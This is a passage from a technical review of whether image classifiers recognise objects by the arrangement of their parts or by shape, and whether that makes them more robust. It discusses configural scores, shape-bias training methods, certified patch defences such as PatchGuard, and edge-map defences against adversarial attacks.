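where x₁ and x₂ are the two pictures in a pair, y₁ and y₂ are the correct animals, and the bracket counts 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that used only the contents of the tiles would give the same answer to both pictures and would score exactly zero. This is the main advantage over shape bias, which a network can raise just by becoming worse at recognising texture.

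Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. To obtain a human baseline, they also showed people each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise. The best networks came close to the human baseline.

| Network | Training | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | Labelled photographs | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Labelled photographs | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% |
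| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Photographs without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, a larger vision transformer | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.35% for the one trained on labels and 74.96% for SigLIP. Yet the label-trained network named both animals in 17 of the 72 pairs, while SigLIP did so in 56. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, and the claim that deep networks cannot use it is out of date.

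Doshi and colleagues found that three methods substantially raised shape bias but barely changed the CSS. They compared networks trained on repainted photographs with ordinary ones, networks that kept only their most active units with ones that kept them all, and ten ResNet-50s with different adversarial training budgets. Repainting the training photographs seems to discourage the use of texture without teaching a network how parts fit together.

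The reason the high scorers do so well is less certain. Doshi and colleagues credit training that ties small pieces of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for instance, trains one copy of a network on small crops to match the output of another copy that receives larger crops. Training with captions may have a similar effect, since a crop has to match a description of the entire scene. Networks trained to fill in missing pixels did not show the same ability. But the networks also trained on different collections of pictures, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

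How a transformer represents position also matters. A standard ViT-B/16 attaches a learned position code to each patch. Doshi and colleagues also tested versions, again trained with labels, that represent patch positions relative to one another. One such version scored 38.9%, and several using a scheme called rotary embedding scored between 48.6% and 52.8%. The score therefore doubled without captions or self-supervised training.

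The test uses pictures of just nine animals, all painted in one style, and the generator may produce only certain kinds of arrangement. Unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the low scores, because even low-scoring networks could classify single pictures from the set. When Doshi and colleagues made 1,440 more pairs, the scores correlated with the original ones at 0.99, so the ranking does not depend on the particular pictures chosen.

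It is less clear how much of the whole object a network needs to take in to pass the test. Rearranging the tiles creates new patterns where their edges meet, and a network might recognise the animals from these patterns. Doshi and colleagues argue that BagNet's result rules this out, because it scored near chance even though its squares can straddle the seams. That excludes patterns up to 33 pixels wide, but each tile is 64 pixels wide before cropping. A network that related two neighbouring tiles, such as those showing an ear and the top of a head, would therefore relate features across a much larger area than BagNet can, without taking in the whole animal.

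### Cutting the links between distant patches

Researchers can use vision transformers to test how far apart parts of a picture can be while the relations between them remain useful. A transformer processes the patches of a picture in a series of blocks, and patches can affect one another only through self-attention. Disabling some of these connections therefore shows which ones classification depends on.

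DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues restricted one block at a time so that each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps, counted along rows and columns. In the opposite condition, each patch could receive information only from patches beyond that distance. They did not restrict the class token, an extra element that gathers information from all the patches and provides the basis for the final answer.

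Restricting a middle block of DINOv2 to nearby patches changed the class token considerably and sharply lowered the CSS, while restricting it to distant patches had almost no effect. Neither restriction had much effect in the first and last blocks. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels, which already had a low CSS, depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions across a distance of more than two patches are necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's score.

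The experiment gives better evidence that information from distant patches is necessary than that it is sufficient, because only one block was restricted at a time and the others could still pass information between neighbours. For a patch in the middle of the picture, the nearby condition left 13 of the 256 patches (itself and the 12 within two steps), while the distant condition left 243. Some of the damage in the nearby condition may therefore come from losing so many patches, whatever their distance. Blocking equal numbers of near and far patches would separate the effect of distance from the effect of number.

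Another analysis gives the conclusion some independent support, because it does not block any connections. Doshi and colleagues compared the internal representations of pairs of pictures that had the same tiles but showed different animals, had different tiles but showed the same animal, or differed in both. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same tiles had the most similar representations. From just past the middle of the network, the representations of pictures of the same animal grew more alike, and by the end shared tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles had the most similar representations throughout.

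Across the 86 networks, CSS correlated positively with the animal's influence on the final representation (0.80) and negatively with the tiles' influence (−0.70). Networks with high scores seem to convert local detail into a representation that depends on how that detail is arranged.

### Does configural recognition bring robustness?

Doshi and colleagues compared the CSS and accuracy-corrected shape bias each with four other measures of how networks process images.

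| Measure | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy pictures | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object over its background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Reliance on phase, which carries much of a picture's spatial structure | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of detail needed to recognise objects | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The CSS was the better predictor each time, and the differences were statistically significant. The noise test applied five types of noise, at several strengths, to photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Its result is the most direct evidence here that configural recognition is associated with fewer errors on unfamiliar images.

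These are still correlations across networks that differ in many ways. The lowest scorers include BagNets, and the highest include large transformers trained on very large image sets, which might resist noise for reasons unrelated to arrangement. A more convincing test would change only how a network uses configuration. The versions of ViT-B/16 with different position codes would be good candidates, but Doshi and colleagues report only CSS for them.

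None of the four measures involves an attacker. But different amounts of adversarial training left the CSS of the ten ResNet-50s almost unchanged, which implies that a network can become resistant to attack without acquiring configural recognition.

The CSS results do not show whether configural recognition makes DINOv2, SigLIP or EVA-CLIP resistant to attack. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a high score shows that a network's output depends on how the tiles are arranged but does not limit how much a faint change to every tile can alter that output. Attention is also differentiable, so an attacker can follow its gradient as in any other network. The two ViT-B/16 networks would suit a direct test because they have similar accuracy but very different scores.

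Jang and colleagues tried to isolate the arrangement of parts more strictly, using pictures made of handwritten letters. In their local task, each class had its own set of letters, and the arrangement was the same across classes. In the configural task, all classes had the same letters and differed only in arrangement. Each task had 24 classes. After training on 4 to 20 of them, a network was given one example from each of four new classes and had to match a rotated or resized picture to the right example.

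Networks learned both tasks well, and the two cues worked about equally well when the pictures were only rotated or resized. When the test pictures contained unfamiliar letters, performance on the local task dropped sharply, though it stayed above chance, while performance on the configural task hardly changed. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose class could be identified from either the letters or their arrangement. When tested on each cue separately, the networks did much better with arrangement.

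Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that configural processing makes recognition robust. But replacing the letters changes what the local task depends on and leaves intact what the configural task depends on. Keeping the letters and scrambling their positions should favour the local cue instead. The study partly supports this, because Jang and colleagues shuffled the letters during training and testing to stop networks from using position in the local task, and the networks still solved it. Each cue survives changes to the other, so which one is more robust depends on what is likely to change. Real objects often keep their arrangement when their surfaces vary, as a cat does in a drawing, but their arrangement can also change, as when a person sits down, scissors open or a car loses a door.

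Nothing in the training required the networks to prefer arrangement when both cues were available, so that preference is harder to dismiss. Jang and colleagues found it in networks with and without feedback connections, so feedback does not seem necessary for configural processing. The preference was stronger in a pretrained vision transformer than in a pretrained ResNet, and it varied with the loss function. They also report similar results with photographs of faces. The letter experiments tested robustness to rotation, resizing and new letters, but not to adversarial attacks.

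Convolutional networks can also learn configuration outside such artificial tasks. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* found that two networks trained to recognise faces detected changes in a face's layout as well as in its features. Almost all faces have the same parts in the same order, so learning small differences in layout helps a network tell people apart. Many ImageNet classes differ in their parts, so a network can often separate them without learning layout.

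In the letter experiments, units in early layers responded more to particular letters and units in later layers more to their arrangement, much like the shift from tiles to animals in EVA-CLIP. The order can reverse for scenes. *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* (Tang, Chin and colleagues, 2022) tested four convolutional networks on scenes in which either the objects or their layout had been changed. The networks were more sensitive to layout in early stages and to object identity in later ones. A kitchen is still a kitchen if the kettle and the toaster change places, so it may make sense for a network to discard the layout of a scene while keeping the layout of an animal.

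### A case where local evidence is safer

Limiting a network to local detail makes it possible to prove that some of its answers are safe from patch attacks. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region as much as they like but cannot touch the rest of the picture. A physical example is a sticker on a road sign. An ordinary perturbation budget instead limits how much each pixel can change.

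Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs by covering 3% of each picture with a hostile patch. They attribute this to the network's large receptive fields. A feature's receptive field is the region of the picture that can affect it, and for the final features of ResNet-50 this region is 483 pixels wide, wider than the picture. The patch can therefore influence almost every feature, and it can produce values extreme enough to dominate the average.

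Suppose instead that a network classifies many small squares separately and each square casts one vote. Let the squares be r pixels wide and start every s pixels, and let the hostile patch be p pixels wide. Along one axis, a square overlaps the patch only if it starts no later than the patch's last pixel and no earlier than r − 1 pixels before the patch's first. That leaves p + r − 1 possible starting pixels, and since only every s-th pixel starts a square, the patch can touch at most

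w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

squares along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. In two dimensions it can change at most k = w² votes.

For a BagNet with 17-pixel squares starting every 8 pixels, a picture 224 pixels wide gives 26 × 26 = 676 votes. A patch covering about 1% of the picture is 22 pixels wide, so

w = ⌈(22 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 5 and k = 25.

In the worst case, the attacker takes all 25 votes from the right class and gives them to its closest rival, which narrows the gap by 50. If "cat" has 400 votes and "dog" has 120, the worst possible patch leaves "cat" ahead by 375 to 145. Whenever the gap exceeds 2k, the answer is certified without having to run an attack, meaning no patch of that size can change the answer, wherever the attacker puts the patch and however well they know the network.

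Larger squares weaken the guarantee. If they were 129 pixels wide, the same picture would have only 12 × 12 = 144 of them, and all would overlap in the middle, so a single patch there could change every vote. Long-range connections weaken the guarantee in the same way, and high-scoring transformers depend on them to relate distant parts of an image. Many patches may still leave a transformer's answer unchanged, but counting votes cannot prove this.

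PatchGuard improves on simple voting by using the strength of each square's evidence and the fact that the corrupted squares are close together. For each class, it deletes the w-by-w window with the most evidence and adds up the rest. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and "dog" has 40 points of evidence outside the attacked window. If the attacker adds 1,000 points for "dog" inside that window, it becomes the strongest and PatchGuard deletes it, leaving 40. If the attacker adds so few points that another window is stronger, PatchGuard deletes at least as much evidence as the attacker added, so the total is still at most 40. The attacker can also erase the evidence for "cat" inside the patch, and PatchGuard will then delete the strongest remaining window for "cat" as well. A picture is therefore certified only if "cat" would still win after losing both windows, for every possible position of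 the patch.

Xiang and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one that classifies narrow strips of the picture and takes a majority vote. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs the network classifies correctly whatever patch the attacker uses.

| Area of the patch | PatchGuard, no attack | PatchGuard, certified | Votes over strips, no attack | Votes over strips, certified |
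|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 44.4% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% | 44.4% | 11.2% |

Without an attack, an undefended ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of the same photographs right, about 21 points more than PatchGuard. The gap is much smaller on a task with only ten classes, where PatchGuard scored 95.2% without an attack and ResNet-50 scored 99.6%. PatchGuard's certified accuracy on that task was 89.0% against a 1% patch.

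A network needs enough detail in each square to recognise anything, so smaller squares are not always better. On the ten-class task, with a 3% patch, certified accuracy was 79.8% for 9-pixel squares, 83.0% for 17-pixel ones and 82.1% for 33-pixel ones. Two defences that followed PatchGuard's first release, BagCert and Randomized Cropping, also combine evidence from small regions by majority vote. These results show that ignoring the arrangement of parts can be an advantage against an attacker, but they do not prove that every certified defence has to work this way.

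The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays inside one region of known size. An attacker who may change every pixel by 4/255 can affect all 676 squares. Then k equals the total number of votes, and no gap is large enough to certify the answer.

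## Shape-based recognition and errors on unfamiliar images

According to the fourth premise, a machine that uses stable, human-like features would make fewer mistakes on images unlike its training images. Most tests of this have used shape, because researchers know several ways to raise a network's shape bias and can then measure its accuracy on noisy, blurred or drawn pictures. But each method also changes something else about the training, and any improvement may come from that other change.

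### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues first argued that shape-based recognition makes classifiers more robust, using Stylized ImageNet, the collection of repainted photographs that had raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. They tested networks on pictures distorted in ways absent from training: two kinds of noise, lower contrast, removal of coarse or fine detail, and local warping. The network trained on repainted photographs did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost all of these distortions, and on some it matched or beat people. On undistorted photographs, its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both collections, with a last round on ordinary photographs, brought that accuracy to 76.7%.

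Geirhos and colleagues credited shape. The second half of their paper's title states that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness.

The one exception, blurring, fits this explanation badly. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves the large outlines, so a network that used shape should cope well with it. Yet the network trained on repainted photographs did worse on blurred pictures than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail. If so, this weakness depended on the content of the network's training pictures, and its strengths might too.

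Repainting makes texture useless as a guide to the class, which pushes a network to rely on shape. It also shows the network each class with thousands of different surfaces, which could train it to ignore changes of appearance in general, whichever features it uses. Training on altered copies of pictures, called data augmentation, often helps for reasons unrelated to shape. Separating the two effects required an experiment that raised shape bias without adding the variety.

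### Line drawings in place of paintings

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, did this with line drawings. They used 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. An edge detector turned each training photograph into a black-and-white drawing that kept the main contours and almost none of the texture. They trained the network on the drawings for 75 passes through the data, then on drawings and photographs together for another 75, so that it could still classify photographs.

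They also randomised style inside the network. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of a feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter) capture much of an image's style, so during training on ordinary photographs they replaced both with random numbers:

X̂ = σ̂ · (X − μ)/σ + μ̂,

where X is the feature map, σ̂ lies between 0.1 and 1, and μ̂ lies between −1 and 1. On 400 cue-conflict images, this raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 86 after training on photographs alone, and from 155 to 193 after training with line drawings.

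To find out which element of repainting mattered, Mummadi and colleagues then built training sets that combined the elements differently. In one, they applied painting styles to the line drawings, which gives variety and contours without natural texture. In another, they blended those repainted drawings half and half with the original photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network named by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. All the networks scored about 87% on intact pictures.

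| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Line drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted line drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Line drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted line drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

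Training on line drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. Adding painting styles to the drawings raised that accuracy by almost ten points. Blending in the photographs, with their texture, raised it by another seven points, while shape answers fell from 55 to 22. Accuracy therefore rose with the variety of styles and with natural detail, and Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the extra shape bias was a by-product.

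They measured shape bias by counting shape answers. The usual ratio changes the order of the networks, with repainted photographs having a stronger effect on shape bias (94%) than line drawings (75%). The conclusion still holds, because line drawings raised the ratio from 22% to 75% without helping on corrupted pictures, and the most robust network had a ratio of only 63%.

The result also held in ResNet-50, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and a second version of ResNet-18. In each, training on line drawings left accuracy on corrupted pictures slightly below that of ordinary training, while training on repainted photographs raised it by 15 to 20 points. Styles taken from other photographs in the same 20 classes worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

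Another experiment suggests that ordinary training already produces much of what a network needs. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers using a few adjustable numbers. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze all its filters, and adjusted only those numbers on pictures with one type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on blurred pictures and from 61% to 83% on speckled ones. These gains show that the existing filters were already extracting usable information from corrupted pictures, but the rest of the network had given it too little weight. They don't measure robustness to unfamiliar images, because the network was adjusted on the same type of corruption. Adjusting the same numbers on repainted photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

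However, a line drawing represents shape crudely, because it discards shading and a detector may miss faint contours or draw false ones. A network trained to find thin lines might also be unusually sensitive to noise, which creates and breaks them. The experiment shows that more shape bias is not enough to make a network resist corruptions, but a better representation of shape might still help. The experiment also did not test changes of style, such as cartoons and sketches, where outlines should be most useful.

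### Better on drawings, worse under noise

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, including blur, rotation, simulated weather and covered patches. They tested every network on 17 sets of altered pictures. Five sets changed the style, for example to sketches or silhouettes, and twelve degraded the picture with noise, blur and similar effects.

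As shape bias rose across these networks, accuracy usually rose on the style sets and fell on the degraded ones. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that designers should aim directly at robustness instead of shape bias. Part of the rise on the style sets comes from the test design, because one of the five sets is the cue-conflict set they also used to calculate shape bias, but this overlap doesn't explain the fall on the degraded sets.

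The augmentations that helped most were darkening the training pictures, stretching them unevenly and shifting them sideways, in that order. These have little to do with shape or texture. Golpayegani and colleagues infer that ImageNet's photographs have similar lighting, show objects from few angles and usually place them in the centre. Uneven stretching raised average accuracy on the 17 sets from 38.9% to 43.0%, and accuracy on intact pictures from 89.1% to 94.9%. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since each augmented set was twice the size of the original. A wavy distortion, however, lowered average accuracy by 3.5%.

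Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, asked whether shape bias predicts robustness among networks that other researchers had trained for many different purposes. They compared 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet without extra images, so that neither the network's design nor the source of the data could explain the differences. The training methods included ordinary augmentation, training on repainted photographs, adversarial training, self-supervised learning and modern training recipes.

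They measured shape bias and two other traits on which networks and people differ, both related to how fine the detail a network uses is. They then correlated these traits with accuracy on ordinary test photographs, corrupted pictures, pictures in other styles, and adversarially attacked pictures. No trait predicted accuracy on all four. Networks with higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, with no significant outliers. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fooled a network, only strongly texture-biased networks improved much. But the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, scored 10.4% lower than the best one, whose shape bias was 17%.

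Gavrikov and Keuper also explain why earlier studies had found clearer links. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest, and sometimes the opposite one, so a study of one family could find a correlation that did not hold for the other. When Gavrikov and Keuper held the network's design constant, many published correlations disappeared. Accuracy on most of the test sets rose and fell together, but Stylized ImageNet was an exception, so a network's resistance to texture changes is a poor guide to its resistance to other changes. To the researchers' surprise, generalisation did correlate with how well a network classifies pictures reduced to their fine detail, which people can barely recognise.

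The correlations across 48 networks do not rule out that greater reliance on shape would help if nothing else about a network changed. But they make shape bias a poor target to optimise, as do the known problems with how it is scored.

### Newer methods that encourage shape

Several recent papers nonetheless report gains from methods meant to make classifiers rely more on shape, but some separate the effect of shape from other causes much better than others.

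Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, changed the loss function instead of the training pictures. Their first method rests on the idea that shape lies mostly in coarse detail and texture in fine detail. The first three layers of a ResNet-18 process each picture x and a blurred copy x′, and the loss grows when the two sets of outputs, a(x) and a(x′), differ:

L = L_classification + 0.2 · (mean squared difference between a(x) and a(x′)).

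Their second method is contrastive. It moves the network's representations of pictures from the same class closer together and those of different classes further apart, on the assumption that members of a class are more alike in shape than in texture.

The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a version of it with 19 types of corruption. One network, included for comparison, had "push-pull" layers, which are inspired by inhibition between neurons in the visual system.

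| Network | Intact pictures | All corruptions | Noise only | Blur only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.8% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 70.9% |
| Blurred-copy loss | 84.2% | 68.6% | 49.6% | 72.8% |
| Contrastive loss | 86.2% | 69.1% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Push-pull layers | 82.6% | 70.3% | 65.5% | 70.9% |

The results of Ranabhat and colleagues provide little evidence about shape. The blurred-copy loss gained 0.3 points overall, little enough that a different random start might produce it, and it helped mainly with blur, which the network had in effect been trained on. The contrastive loss improved accuracy more on intact pictures than on corrupted ones, so the drop from one to the other grew from 16.5 to 17.1 points. The push-pull design, which is not meant to promote shape recognition, was the most robust. All the networks were also weak by the standards of this dataset, on which the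 ordinary ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues scored 95%. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, and they acknowledge that the contrastive loss may reward shortcuts such as backgrounds that often accompany a class.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, give shape a more definite role. They start from neuroscientist David Marr's theory that the visual system detects boundaries and surfaces before it identifies objects. Contrastive learning without labels normally skips that stage and trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture.

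Li and colleagues used silhouettes to add shape information back. A separate program cuts out the main object in each training picture, and the network converts the resulting silhouettes into lists of numbers. A clustering method groups similar silhouettes and averages each group's lists to get a "shape prototype". The network then learns to represent each photograph close to the prototype of its silhouette, in addition to the usual task of matching altered copies of the same photograph.

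The network was a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. After 100 passes through the data using silhouettes, a simple classifier trained on the network's representations was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for MoCo v2, a standard contrastive method. After 400 passes, silhouettes reached 71.8% and MoCo v2 reached 77.0%. Using silhouettes for the first 100 passes and MoCo v2 for the other 300 gave 78.0%. So shape sped up early learning but hindered it later.

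The silhouette network was the only one tested that chose shape more often than texture on cue-conflict images. Its average accuracy on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Golpayegani and colleagues also used was significantly higher than that of the standard methods. This is better evidence that shape improves robustness than the CIFAR-10 results, because the training explicitly uses whole outlines and shape bias did rise. But one of the 17 sets consists of silhouettes and another of cue-conflict images, and both favour a network trained in this way. The silhouettes are also an extra type of training picture and add information from the program that cut them out. A control with extra pictures that are just as varied, but lack useful outlines, would show how much of the gain comes from shape.

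### A test with edges and several controls

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) comes closer to such a control. It starts from the event camera, which records only changes in brightness at each pixel. Areas of uniform brightness produce no signal, while edges produce a strong one whenever the camera or the scene moves. Other researchers had already used such a camera to film the ImageNet photographs displayed on a monitor, and had trained a ResNet-34 on the recordings. The network classified 48.4% of them correctly.

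Kihara and colleagues used that network as a teacher for a second ResNet-34, which received ordinary photographs. The student learned from the correct labels and also tried to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the recording of the same photograph. This technique is called distillation. The loss was

L = (1 − α) · L_labels + α · T² · L_teacher,

where L_teacher measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities and T, set to 3, smooths them before the comparison. The main version had α = 0.2, and another had α = 1, which leaves out the labels altogether.

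The study is useful because it compares many students with the same design. Some copied teachers trained on ordinary photographs, greyscale photographs, pure black-and-white photographs or line drawings. Others had no teacher and trained on noisy, repainted or adversarially altered pictures. The table orders them by shape bias.

| How the ResNet-34 was trained | Shape bias | Intact photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
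|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 73.9% | 23.7% |
| Teacher trained on ordinary photographs | 21% | 74.7% | 24.4% |
| Teacher trained on grey photographs | 25% | 74.6% | 25.6% |
| Noise added in training | 26% | 74.4% | 25.4% |
| Teacher trained on line drawings | 27% | 71.2% | 27.9% |
| Teacher trained on black-and-white pictures | 28% | 64.8% | 23.5% |
| Event-camera teacher | 38% | 69.7% | 28.1% |
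| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 43% | 72.2% | 30.8% |
| Event-camera teacher, no labels | 49% | 53.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 66.0% | 21.3% |

Among the seven of these networks that kept at least 69% accuracy on intact photographs, accuracy on sketches rose almost in step with shape bias. The other three had lost so much accuracy on intact photographs that their shape bias helped little. Seven networks is a small sample, but the pattern matches the results of Golpayegani and colleagues on changes of style.

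Distillation from a teacher trained on ordinary photographs barely improved the student's accuracy on sketches, so distillation alone does not explain the gain. Distillation from a teacher trained on line drawings improved it about as much as distillation from the event-camera teacher. In both cases the student's own photographs went through the same augmentations as in ordinary training. Of the newer studies, this one gives the best evidence that information about edges can itself reduce errors on drawings.

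On corrupted images, the event-camera student did better than the ordinary network under fog and JPEG compression. It was no better, and sometimes worse, under the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, and it did worse under heavy blur, heavy pixelation and strong contrast changes. Kihara and colleagues explain that random noise disturbs coarse and medium detail as well as fine detail, and that most edge information is in the coarse and medium range. A network that depends more on edges is therefore hurt more by noise. This may also explain why line drawings did not help in Mummadi and colleagues' experiments.

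The event-camera student's advantage on sketches shrank when both networks were trained better. Kihara and colleagues retrained them for 300 passes with stronger augmentation, which included blending pairs of pictures. The ordinary network's accuracy on sketches rose from 23.7% to 27.0%, while the student scored 28.9%. Better training without any emphasis on shape thus gave the ordinary network three quarters of the gain that the event-camera teacher had originally produced. The ordinary network's accuracy on intact photographs also rose, to 75.9%, compared with 70.8% for the student.

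Under this recipe the student did depend more on the layout of the picture. When Kihara and colleagues cut test photographs into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces, the ordinary network was still 53.8% accurate, but the student's accuracy was only 37.5%. Holistic recognition requires this dependence on layout, but it is a handicap on shuffled pictures.

### More data and larger networks

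Even the best of these networks misclassified more than two thirds of the sketches. Networks trained on far larger and more varied collections, with no special emphasis on shape, have reduced errors on unfamiliar images more than these networks did.

OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which was trained on captioned pictures, was more accurate than people on the distorted and restyled pictures that Wolff and colleagues used, despite its much lower shape bias. When they blurred the pictures enough to make its shape bias human-like, it made more mistakes and lost that lead.

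A high score from such a network is hard to interpret because the network may have trained on pictures like those in the test. A large collection of captioned pictures from the web is likely to include cartoons, sketches, foggy scenes and badly compressed files. Gavrikov and Keuper left out all networks trained on outside data for this reason. Someone who only needs a classifier that can read a sketch has no reason to care whether the skill came from a better way of seeing or from training on many sketches, but the difference matters a great deal for the fourth premise, because a network can learn to read drawings through practice instead of human-like recognition.

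Scale may also make recognition somewhat more human-like, since the networks with the highest configural scores had mostly been trained with captions or on very large datasets. Shape-promoting methods may help less as networks improve. Kihara and colleagues found that the event-camera teacher seemed to help less in their two largest networks. In one of these, ConvNeXt-Base, the teacher also lowered accuracy on intact photographs from 81.5% to 78.4%.

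### Classes that shape does not define

The argument for shape depends on outlines identifying the class, which they do for bicycles and teapots but not in many practical tasks. In satellite pictures, a wheat field and a meadow may have the same rectangular outline and differ only in colour and grain. Pathologists examining stained tissue slides look at the colour, density and texture of cells as well as their form. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' finding that networks trained on such pictures rely on texture and colour.

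A network that has learned to discount those cues can do worse on such tasks. Kihara and colleagues froze their trained networks and fitted a simple classifier on top for each of 19 other image datasets. The student of the line-drawing teacher dropped from 90.0% to 88.3% on satellite pictures and from 64.6% to 62.5% on bird species, many of which differ mainly in plumage. The event-camera student did worst, relative to ordinary training, on satellite pictures, birds, tissue slides, pet breeds and food.

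This division is imperfect. Chest X-rays, which have no colour, were among the collections where the event-camera student gained most. A collection consisting entirely of textures also ranked sixth out of 19, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the student had simply switched from relying on texture to relying on shape.

Shape can mislead even on everyday objects. Li and colleagues' silhouette clusters matched the true classes increasingly well early in training, then less well, because the network was grouping objects with similar outlines regardless of class. An orange and a tennis ball have the same silhouette, so a classifier needs information about their surfaces to tell them apart.

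## Shape-based recognition and adversarial attack

Training a network to use shape can help it recognise drawings. Resisting an attacker is harder, because a network that uses outlines has to compute them from pixels that the attacker can change. Researchers have tried to protect classifiers by giving them edge maps, showing them each picture at several resolutions, and training them on pictures that imitate a child's developing sight. The natural comparison for these methods is adversarial training, which is not designed to teach a network about shape.

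### What adversarial training achieves

Reznik and colleagues' study of human categories used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks with high robustness. Two of them, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack. The attacks in that table had a budget of 4/255.

| Network | AutoAttack | PGD, 100 steps | No attack | Weights, in millions |
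|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 63.9% | 79.7% | 197 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 74.7% | 87 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 45 |

Swin-L's 62.3% is a reasonable point of comparison, though larger networks or training sets may have produced higher scores. The figures come from a random sample of 1,000 validation photographs, so each could easily be off by three points.

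All four networks were trained on photographs attacked with three steps of PGD at the same budget of 4/255. Three trained for 300 passes through the data with strong augmentation, while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule. The two largest did best, and since one is a transformer and the other is convolutional, neither design seems essential.

Even so, AutoAttack made Swin-L misclassify more than a fifth of the photographs it otherwise classified correctly. PGD alone overestimates these networks' accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 4.3 points, although nothing in their design interferes with gradients. Results for a shape-based defence tested only with PGD, or with a smaller attack budget, therefore can't be compared directly with the AutoAttack figures in the table.

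### Giving the network an edge map

The most direct way to make a network use shape is to run an edge detector over the picture and give the network the result. Borji (2020) tried two versions of this in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, reasoning that reliance on texture is perhaps the main reason convolutional networks are vulnerable to attack.

One version adds the edge map to the three colour channels as a fourth and adversarially trains the network on all four. The program computes a new edge map for each new picture, attacked or not. The other version uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to produce realistic pictures by competing with a second network that tries to detect fakes. The GAN turns the edge map into a clean picture, and the classifier receives only that picture.

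Sun and colleagues built a similar pair of systems. EdgeNetRob classifies the edge map directly, while EdgeGANRob first uses a GAN to fill in the missing texture. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) reports that adding edge features made the networks more robust but considerably less accurate on clean images.

Some of these systems test the holistic argument better than others. A network with an extra edge channel still receives the original colours, so it can still use texture, and adversarial training may provide most of its protection. Comparing it with a network given the same adversarial training without edges would show how much the edges add, and Borji does report that edge information improves other methods of adversarial training. EdgeNetRob is a purer test because its classifier receives only edges. Its loss of accuracy is unsurprising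 for the same reason, since many classes differ mainly in colour or surface.

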